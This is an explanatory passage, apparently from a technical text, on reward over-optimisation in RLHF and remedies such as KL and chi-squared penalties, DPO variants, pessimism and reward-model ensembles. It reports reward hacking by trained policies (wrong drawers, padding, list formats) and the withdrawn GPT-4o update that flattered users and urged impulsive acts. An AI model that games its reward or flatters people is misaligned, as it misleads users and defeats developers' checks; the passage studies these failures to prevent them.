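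This explanation relies only on scores from before training, so it can be used as a warning. The researchers tested it on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The main alternative to stacking the decoy was stacking the red cube, so they compared the average scores of those two outcomes. They predicted over-optimisation in one of three arrangements. Training on Robometer raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. Such predictions were correct in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of them before training. Someone still has to think of the relevant type of failure, but needs to label it in only a few hundred attempts.

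They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, they put the objects that the instruction didn't mention back in their original places, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer. An attempt then earned no reward for opening the wrong drawer. Success rose by 14.1 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by only 1.9, about the same as when true completion was the reward. The evidence covers two simple tasks, but it shows that an average over all failures can be the wrong measure.

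### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A similar gap between checks and behaviour appeared in a widely used product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

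OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The programmer Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one that followed. In passages that Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

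According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's offline evaluations before release did not detect the model's sycophancy, and testers had no explicit instructions to look for it. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users liked it in trials that compared it with the old version, and this persuaded the company to release it.

The case shows that a useful reward signal can still do harm when its weight in the total reward grows. As OpenAI pointed out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The case also shows that user approval in a short trial can favour the same answers as the faulty reward, because both reflect what people like at the moment they read an answer.

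The GPT-4o update is much weaker evidence about the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. OpenAI changed the mixture of rewards rather than optimising one fixed reward for too long, and its explanation was given afterwards and didn't come from an experiment that varied only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings also aren't comparisons between two answers. A reward model that predicted them perfectly could still have taught GPT-4o to flatter, if users gave flattering answers a thumbs-up.

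## Penalties for moving away from the starting policy

Outside an experiment, nobody has a gold reward to show when true performance has peaked. Developers can still limit how far training moves the policy, on the grounds that a learned reward is most reliable for behaviour like that in the comparisons. The usual way is to subtract a penalty from the learned reward, so that training maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

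Here β is the strength of the penalty, not the fitted constant in the formulas for gold reward.

This problem has an exact solution, which Luo and colleagues used to explain why their robots opened the wrong drawer. For a given prompt, moving a little probability to a response y changes the objective at a rate of r̂(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), minus a constant. At the optimum the rate must be the same for every response, since otherwise shifting probability from one response to another would raise the objective. It follows that

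π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A strong penalty leaves the policy close to the reference policy, and a very weak one puts almost all the probability on the highest-scoring response. No other policy with the same KL divergence has a higher learned reward. A given value of β means little by itself, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

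### An example with three outputs

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example in which the learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score:

| | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| True quality | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Learned reward | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

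Output C is the worst of the three but has the highest learned reward. Because it is rare, the learned reward still correlates positively with quality under the reference policy. Gans shows that as β approaches zero, average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4. The formula also gives the results for particular penalties:

| β | A | B | C | Learned reward | True quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
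| No training | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.60 |
| 0.005 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |

Training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.14/β), and the odds of C against A by e^(0.02/β). At β = 0.1 these factors are 4.1 and 1.2, so training mainly replaces B with A, which is an improvement. At β = 0.005 the second factor is 55, and C replaces A.

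The strong penalty works here because r̂ overrates C only slightly relative to A. If C's learned reward were 0.9, quality would drop to 0.69 even at β = 0.1. The best β therefore depends on the errors in r̂, which the developer doesn't know.

### The penalty in Gao and colleagues' runs

Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in reinforcement learning with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Runs with a penalty followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence from the starting policy as runs without one, but levelled off sooner, so the penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. However, it lacks the worst-case guarantee of Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule.

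The penalty raised the learned reward at a given KL divergence, as one would expect from the exact solution, which has the highest learned reward possible at its KL divergence. But the gold reward was no higher, so the penalty only widened the gap between the two rewards. Gao's team therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

They also had some evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the settings of the training algorithm), so it is not a strong reason to give up penalties. PPO complicates the result further because it already discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version of itself. This also slows the drift away from the reference policy, and appeared to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty. The researchers didn't know why.

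KL divergence also doesn't measure whether a change in the policy matters. A policy can move a long way without affecting either reward, and Gao and colleagues point out that a very small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially.

### Rare outputs with enormous scores

Suppose that one response in 100,000 has a learned score of 1,000 because of an error, while ordinary responses score about 0. A policy that gives this response one time in 100, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, has an average score about 10 points higher. Its KL divergence is

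0.01 × ln(0.01/0.00001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.99999) ≈ 0.06 nats.

Suppose the starting policy gives a response with a score of 10,000 one time in 10 million. Training the policy to give that response one time in 1,000 adds about 10 points to the average score, but the KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.008 nats. By comparison, sampling two responses and choosing the better one gives a divergence of 0.19 nats.

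Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of a score above s shrinks more slowly than e^(−ts) for every positive t. With an exponential tail, higher scores become rare so quickly that relying on them stops reducing the KL divergence needed for a given gain.

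If true values are light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy can't have a much higher true reward, so almost all the gain in score is error. The true reward need not fall much either, because 99% of the responses in the example come from the reference policy, though the remaining 1% could be harmful.

The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a policy. A policy gradient algorithm that starts from the reference policy would sample the overrated response only about once in 100,000 times. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that a bounded or light-tailed reward would rule out the problem. But bounding the reward can cause other errors. For example, a trading program with a bounded reward would receive the same penalty for all losses beyond some size.

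#### When the errors are harmless

They also prove that the true reward of the best penalised policy can rise without limit as the penalty weakens. Suppose again that a response's score is the sum of its true value, now called V, and an independent error, X. The result holds if both are light-tailed and V has no upper limit.

The exact solution helps explain this. Its multiplier, e^((V+X)/β), is the product of e^(V/β) and e^(X/β). When the true value V and the error X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. Training therefore selects for true value as strongly as it would with a perfect reward model, and the errors only add to the KL divergence.

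Independence matters a great deal. Suppose that true values have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores are exact for responses with true values below −1 or above 1, but have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 for those in between. The errors average zero at every level of true value and none of them is heavy-tailed. Yet extremely high scores now come almost entirely from the middling responses, so selecting for ever higher scores never brings the average true value above 1 in the limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1.)

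#### Tests of real reward models

To find out whether real rewards are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores were roughly normally distributed for the Llama responses and for the random sequences under the smaller model. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for the random sequences were heavy-tailed.

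They also used a search algorithm to find token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This result is very different from the example with a score of 1,000. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed score suggests but does not prove that the errors are also light-tailed.

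If errors in Gao's reward models were also light-tailed, the fall in gold reward must have had another cause. Kwa's team think the cause is that error and true value aren't independent, because features that earn a response an undeserved score, such as padding, may also make it worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

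### Direct preference optimisation

The exact solution also makes it possible to train a policy without a separate reward model. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss that contains only the two policies:

−log logistic( β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) ).

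Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy to minimise this loss on a fixed set of comparisons. The policy serves as its own reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) as the learned reward. If the comparisons determined the reward of every response and the network could represent the solution, DPO would produce the same policy as the two-stage method with a KL penalty.

DPO doesn't avoid over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and three losses, namely DPO's logistic loss, IPO's quadratic loss and SLiC's hinge loss. They measured the win rate as how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset. As the penalty weakened and the KL divergence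 grew, the win rate rose and then fell under all three losses. The form of curve that had fitted gold rewards in reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well.

Runs with a weak penalty often did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to decline, especially with IPO. Within each model size, the accuracy of the policy's implicit reward in predicting preferences had no clear relationship to the policy's win rate, so a developer couldn't have used that accuracy to choose the best version. These results use GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for the true reward.

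Part of the explanation is that the loss doesn't limit the probability of responses outside the data. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, where the first is preferred to the second in one comparison and the second to the first in another. The loss is lowest when the policy has changed the probabilities of these two by the same factor. The policy can achieve this by giving each a probability of 0.5, or by reducing both to almost zero and always giving the third response, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

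The method requires large shifts in probability. With β = 0.1, making a response's implicit reward 1 point higher than another's requires changing the odds between them by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses often fall during training. In the summarisation experiment, performance initially improved as they fell, so falling probabilities do not necessarily indicate a problem.

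### A stronger distance

The example with a score of 1,000 shows how little KL divergence reacts when a very rare response becomes merely uncommon. The chi-squared divergence reacts much more:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²] = E_π[π/π_ref] − 1,

where the subscript shows which policy the responses come from. In both versions of the example it is about 10, although the KL divergence fell from 0.06 to 0.008 nats.

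The χ² divergence of π from π_ref also limits the effect of reward errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from π_ref to π can raise the average error by at most σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the errors under π_ref. A developer can estimate σ from responses like those in the comparisons, at least if the labels are good. If the errors are so heavy-tailed that σ is infinite, the bound gives no finite limit.

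*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) modifies DPO by adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, which replaces log(π/π_ref) in the loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). The method also clips extreme values. For rewards between 0 and R, the KL penalty alone lets training make a response up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as under the starting policy. With the added penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

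A simplified version of one of their examples shows the effect. The reference policy gives a response with a true reward of 0.5 half of the time, and one with a true reward of 0 almost all the rest of the time. One time in 2,000, it gives a third response, whose true reward is also 0. This response never appears in the comparisons, and r̂ happens to score it as 1. The policy's average true reward is 0.25. At β = 0.05, training with the KL penalty produces a policy that gives the overrated response 96% of the time, and the average true reward falls to 0.02. With the chi-squared term, the overrated response appears 0.5% of the time and the average true reward is almost 0.5.

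A stronger KL penalty would prevent most of this damage, since β = 0.15 gives a true reward of 0.47. Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no value of β works well for DPO.

#### The guarantee

Their main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. Let C = E_π*[π*/π_ref], which is small when the reference policy often gives the responses that π* would give. With n comparisons and a suitable β, the true return of the trained policy falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

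V e^(2R) √( C log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

Here V limits the differences in implicit reward, |Π| is the number of policies considered, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The trained policy should therefore do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies poorly. The corresponding guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that training could choose, so they can be useless when some responses are rare.

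The theorem assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the set of policies contains the solution for the true reward. It doesn't protect against mistakes that evaluators make consistently. The factor e^(2R) is also large unless rewards cover a narrow range, and the best β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know. A standard choice of β still gives a bound, but it grows with C instead of √C.

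#### The test against DPO

Huang and colleagues tested the method on the Reddit summarisation task with a model of 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the figures are averages over three runs:

| β | Passes through the data | Win rate with the chi-squared term | Win rate of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
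| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The best results of the two methods differ by less than the uncertainty. With the new method, a badly chosen β or too much training does less damage, which is useful when nobody can see where performance peaks. Part of the gap at β = 0.005 arises because the same β is a stronger restraint in the new method. Even with the new method, the win rate at β = 0.05 fell to 48% after four passes.

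#### A newer argument for the KL penalty

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, found an advantage of the KL penalty when developers can collect more comparisons during training. Without a penalty, two policies can be almost equally good and have no responses in common, so data from one may reveal nothing about the other. With a KL penalty, the paper proves that any policy close to the best in penalised return must also give the best policy's responses reasonably often. If its penalised return is Δ below the best, the coverage number C for the best policy, now measured from this policy instead of π_ref, is at most

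1 + κΔ/β,

where κ grows roughly in proportion to e^(2R/β). For R = 1, β = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the bound is 1.9, so comparisons of this policy's own responses would be informative about the best one. At β = 0.1, the bound is nearly 500 million and says nothing useful. The argument also concerns the best policy for the penalised objective, which may be a long way from the best for the true reward alone.

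### Tasks with many steps

In a task with many steps, a penalty on action probabilities can be small even when behaviour changes a lot. Suppose the reference policy moves a robot left or right with equal probability, and a new policy moves it right 55% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.005 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, though, the robot is on average 100 positions to the right of its start, whereas under the reference policy it would typically be within about 32. The new policy therefore takes the robot to places that the data hardly cover.

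Laidlaw and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to the occupancy measure, which counts the states a policy visits and the actions it takes in them. Their clearest example is the blood glucose task, where the imperfect reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. One policy tended to give only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, but it pushed glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

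Let ρ be the correlation between learned and true rewards over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Measure each gain in return as an average per step, in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy, and scale the occupancy measures to add up to 1. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [ learned gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. If ρ is 0.8, the learned gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, which no longer rules out a loss. They also show that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a bound of this kind.

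The theorem leads to an objective that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the learned return. The multiple should be the standard deviation of the learned reward times √(1 − ρ²), so a less accurate reward needs a stronger penalty. A developer has to estimate ρ without seeing the true reward. The theorem also doesn't guarantee an improvement, because there may be no policy for which the bound is positive.

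Occupancy measures are too large to calculate in realistic tasks. The researchers trained a second network to tell apart the states and actions visited by the two policies, and used its output to estimate the penalty. These are the median true rewards from five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands:

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
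|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty on actions prevented the worst outcomes but gave no real improvement over the reference policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. The occupancy penalty gave a large improvement for glucose and a small one for the pandemic, where training on the true reward did far better than either. Part of the benefit came from using occupancy and part from using chi-squared. With a KL penalty on occupancy, the glucose result was −48.9, nearly as good as with chi-squared, but the grid-world result was only 6.86. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties also tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which helps because a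 developer couldn't use the true reward to pick the best strength, as the researchers did.

None of the four imperfect rewards in the table came from human comparisons, so the results are better evidence about the choice of distance than about learned rewards. The study's fifth task used a learned reward to train a language model that gives a single response. In that setting, occupancy and action penalties are the same, so only the type of divergence matters. The score of a larger reward model served as the true reward. It was 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 after training without a penalty. It was 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with chi-squared, a small difference given that the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between actions and occupancy to matter for language models too, once developers train them over whole conversations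 or on tasks with tools.

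## Rewards that allow for their own uncertainty

A penalty on distance from the reference policy ignores how well the comparisons support each individual reward. A response can be rare under the reference policy and still resemble many that people have judged. Pessimism instead penalises the uncertainty in the reward. Training replaces r̂ with a lower estimate,

r_low(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − k u(x, y),

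where u measures how uncertain the estimate is and k sets the degree of caution. If unfamiliar behaviour gets a high score through a lucky error, its uncertainty is usually high too, so it gains little.

Suppose people compare response A with a standard reply 1,000 times and prefer A 731 times. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's estimated reward is 1.00 higher than the standard reply's, with a standard error of 0.07. They compare response B with the standard reply only five times and prefer B four times, so B's estimated reward is 1.39 higher, with a standard error of 1.12. B has the higher maximum-likelihood estimate. Subtracting two standard errors gives 0.86 for A and −0.85 for B, so a pessimistic rule chooses A. Subtracting more from uncertain estimates counteracts the optimizer's curse, which is most severe for estimates based on few comparisons.

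### Why covering one good policy is enough

Suppose r̂ is always within u of the true reward, and k = 1. The lower estimate then never exceeds the true reward. Training picks the policy with the highest lower estimate, so that policy's true return is at least the lower estimate for the best policy, π*. That estimate is at most 2u below π*'s true return, with u averaged over the responses π* gives. The chosen policy's shortfall is therefore also at most 2u, however uncertain the reward is for responses that π* never gives. Without pessimism, the bound also includes the uncertainty about the chosen policy's responses, which may be very large.

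Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a result of this kind for rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. They take all the sets of weights that are close enough to the maximum likelihood estimate, given the data, and score each policy by the lowest expected reward that any of these sets gives it. With n comparisons and probability 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most about

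c × C × √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is small if the comparisons cover the features of the best policy's responses well. The same bound holds for the shortfall against any other policy, with C measured for that policy.

They also construct a problem with four actions in which the policy based on maximum likelihood has an average shortfall of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Maximum likelihood fits well in the directions that the data cover, but its reward estimate for a poorly covered action can remain far off, and the policy may choose that action.

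The result assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and c grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks. They suggest approximations, including a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

### Several reward models instead of one

For neural networks, the usual way to estimate uncertainty is an ensemble. A developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and lets each of them score every response. The scores then have to become a single reward. The options include the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three models score two responses like this:

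| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response C | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Response D | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Model 1 alone puts D ahead by 1.6. Averaging the models' scores reduces that lead to 0.2. The minimum and the variance penalty both favour C, because two of the models score D lower than Model 1 does.

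The last two rules also depend on a constant that comparisons don't determine. If all of Model 1's scores for this prompt were 3 lower, the minimum would favour D (−0.4, against −2.0 for C), and so would the variance penalty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

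### The first test on language models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment but used ensembles of reward models. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They trained five reward models on each version and used them to optimise a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. The main results are for reward models with 44 million parameters.

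In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, all three ways of combining the scores (the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty) beat the average single reward model. The final gold reward was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and 75% higher with noisy ones (the paper's abstract gives 70%). With noisy labels, the gold reward eventually fell when the scores were combined using the mean, but not when they were combined using the minimum or the variance penalty.

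Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it until the researchers added a KL penalty of 0.01, which didn't notably lower performance. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation took a KL penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance significantly.

The disagreement between the five models shows why the variance penalty helped. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised their mean, but only by about 20% with the penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards responses that some of the models scored too highly.

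Ensembles of four and five models performed similarly, and both were noticeably better than ensembles of three. The benefit remained with more data and with larger reward models, including some about as large as the policy. Training five models takes less compute than pretraining each one separately, because they all start from the same pretrained network.

### Errors that every member shares

Agreement between models trained on the same data does not prove that they are right. If r̂ is a weighted sum of fixed features, the loss normally has a single minimum, so five training runs would give the same reward. They would agree exactly on response B's score, although only five comparisons support it. Neural networks do learn different rewards, but their disagreement reflects chance in training more than the limits of the data.

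Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) analyse averaging reward models from independent training runs in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They prove that as more models are added, a policy trained on their mean approaches the policy trained on the average reward over all possible runs. That limiting policy is the best one for the true reward, under the same KL penalty, only if the models' errors average to zero across runs. Adding more models does not remove an error that the runs share.

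In the earlier best-of-100 example, the error variance was 3 and the selected response had an average true value of 1.25. If one third of that variance is shared across models, averaging five models raises the true value to 1.62, and averaging infinitely many raises it only to 1.77, compared with 2.5 for a perfect reward model.

Eisenstein's team, at Google, tested how much the independence of an ensemble's members matters. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

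The reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and helpful replies. Models with the same pretraining overrated the same responses more often.

In best-of-n on Reddit summaries, with the mean as the combined reward, these were the win rates against the starting policy for the largest of the three sizes:

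| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the ensembles' errors. A separate language model, not trained on these data, also rated the ensembles higher, but its ratings showed more over-optimisation after reinforcement learning.

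The mean usually did as well as the more cautious rules here, unlike in Coste's noisy experiment. This is possibly because Eisenstein and colleagues drew at most 64 responses per prompt, so the policy had far less chance to find a response that a single model overrates.

Even the ensembles whose members had different pretraining failed when every member rewarded the same feature. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies used a particular list format. After reinforcement learning on the ensemble's mean reward, roughly 50% of the model's replies used it. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

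A variance penalty can't correct such errors. Suppose a third response in the earlier example is worthless, but the three models score it 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9. The variance is as low as response C's, so all three rules choose the worthless response. Training can push the policy far from the data, where the models may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

These results are compatible with those of Coste and colleagues. Coste's labels came from a gold reward model, and the noise was random, so the experiment left out the consistent biases of human evaluators. Eisenstein's team used human comparisons in two of their three tasks and looked for specific recurring flaws in the output. Ensembles can reduce over-optimisation, but Coste's stronger finding, that they can eliminate it, may not hold with real preference data.

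### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five models takes five times as much computation to score each response as one model. Weight-averaged reward models (WARM), introduced in 2024, avoid this by averaging the parameters of several fine-tuned models into one network. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, averaging the parameters gives exactly the mean of the models' scores. For a neural network, it can only approximate the mean, and the models have to be similar enough for the averaged network to work.

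That requirement limits what the method can add, because models with the same pretraining form a less diverse ensemble than models pretrained separately. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, the work on weight averaging had used only such models. Averaging also leaves a single network, with no disagreement to subtract from the reward, so the method isn't pessimistic. It removes some of the independent errors with less computation than an ensemble, but it can't remove the shared ones.

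### A Bayesian reward model

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, also use one network, but give it a different final stage. The reward is

r̂(x, y) = Σ θ_j(x, y) Φ_j,

where θ_j is the strength of feature j in a response and Φ_j is the weight of that feature across all responses. Neither can be negative. The model learns a probability distribution for each of them instead of a single number, and a penalty in the loss pulls these distributions towards zero. The aim is to switch off most features, including ones that merely accompany good answers.

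The table shows the accuracy of reward models based on Gemma 2B, an open model. InfoRM is an earlier method designed to filter irrelevant information out of the reward model's internal representation.

| Training comparisons and test | Ordinary | Mean of three | InfoRM | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000, held-out pairs | 68.8% | 69.9% | 71.6% | 74.2% |
| 40,000, RewardBench | 64.5% | 65.2% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
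| 400,000, held-out pairs | 72.1% | 72.8% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| 400,000, RewardBench | 68.2% | 67.0% | 72.7% | 73.2% |

The Bayesian model clearly beat the small ensemble, but its lead over InfoRM was modest. Its learning rate was five times that of the ordinary model, which may explain part of the gap. On a test where the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary model. An ensemble would struggle to correct for length, because its members tend to share a bias towards it. Training a model of 8 billion parameters took 11.86 hours instead of 11.70.

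In best-of-n with up to 405 responses, the ordinary reward model led to over-optimisation but the Bayesian one didn't. However, the gold reward model was trained on the same public collection of comparisons, so it may have some of the same biases.

The evidence from PPO is weaker. The paper reports average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points for two policies across eight benchmarks, but its scores for the individual benchmarks give average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2. Trivia and reading comprehension account for 94% of the first gain. For the second policy, four of the five competing methods had a higher average than the Bayesian model.

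Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from the first policy before and after training. On average they preferred the trained policy's answer in 51% of cases and the original's in 31%. This shows that training helped, but not that an ordinary reward model would have done worse.

Duan and colleagues model uncertainty but don't subtract it from the reward. Any benefit must come from a more accurate estimate, so their method could in principle be combined with pessimism.

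### Good behaviour that pessimism rejects

A lower estimate penalises unfamiliar responses whether they are bad or excellent. Suppose a new kind of response beats the standard reply in nine out of ten comparisons. Its estimated reward is 2.20, more than twice that of response A, but the standard error is 1.05. Subtracting two standard errors leaves 0.09, which is below A's 0.86, so A is preferred. If the new response kept winning at the same rate, its lower estimate would reach 0.98 after 30 comparisons in total, overtaking A's. A fixed dataset doesn't allow for more comparisons, which is one reason to collect new ones for responses whose reward is uncertain.

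Taking the minimum can be especially restrictive, because a good response scores low if even one model underrates it. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that this can lower performance, although the method did well in their experiments. A variance penalty lets the developer adjust the degree of caution, and many settings worked about equally well.

The theoretical guarantee has the same limitation. If the best policy behaves in ways that people have rarely judged, C is large and the pessimistic policy may be much worse than the best one. That loss may be acceptable for a robot that could injure someone, but it is harder to justify when a bad response does little harm and the aim is to find better ones.

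## Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes

A developer who can collect more comparisons can let the policy move into unfamiliar behaviour, because people can judge that behaviour. Training runs in a loop. The developer trains the policy on r̂ for a while, asks people to compare samples of its current behaviour, refits r̂ with their answers added to the data, and continues training on the new r̂.

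New comparisons can correct the error in the overheated room example. The learned reward r̂ is 3 above 90°F only because no comparison involved a hot room. Once the policy heats the room, hot segments appear in the samples, so people can compare them without anyone having foreseen the error. A three-step hot segment has a learned total of 9 and a comfortable one has 3, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 99.8% probability that a person will pick the hot one. When someone picks the comfortable one, the pair adds 6.0 to the loss, about twenty times as much as the correctly predicted pair in the first thermostat example. Refitting therefore lowers r̂ sharply in hot rooms.

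New comparisons can correct a reward model that overrates a behaviour only if some pairs contain one response with that behaviour and one without it. When both responses have it, the excess reward cancels, because the model predicts preferences from the difference between the two rewards. If every response from the current policy has the same flaw, people need to compare some of them with older responses or with responses from another source.

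The loop also can't correct errors that evaluators share, such as mistaking an apparent grasp for a real one.

### Atari agents trained on old rewards

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of the loop by fitting r̂ only to comparisons from the start of training. A program made these comparisons using the true reward, 700 for each robotics task and about 5,000 for each Atari game. The policies did poorly because r̂ captured only part of the true reward. This experiment produced the Pong agent that kept rallies going endlessly, probably because an untrained player loses many points and scores few, so the early clips contain little evidence about scoring.

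In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested whether a reward that had already produced a good agent could safely be used to train another. They first trained agents on nine games, using expert demonstrations and 6,800 comparisons spread over 50 million steps, and updating the learned reward as the agents trained. They then froze r̂ from the best run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

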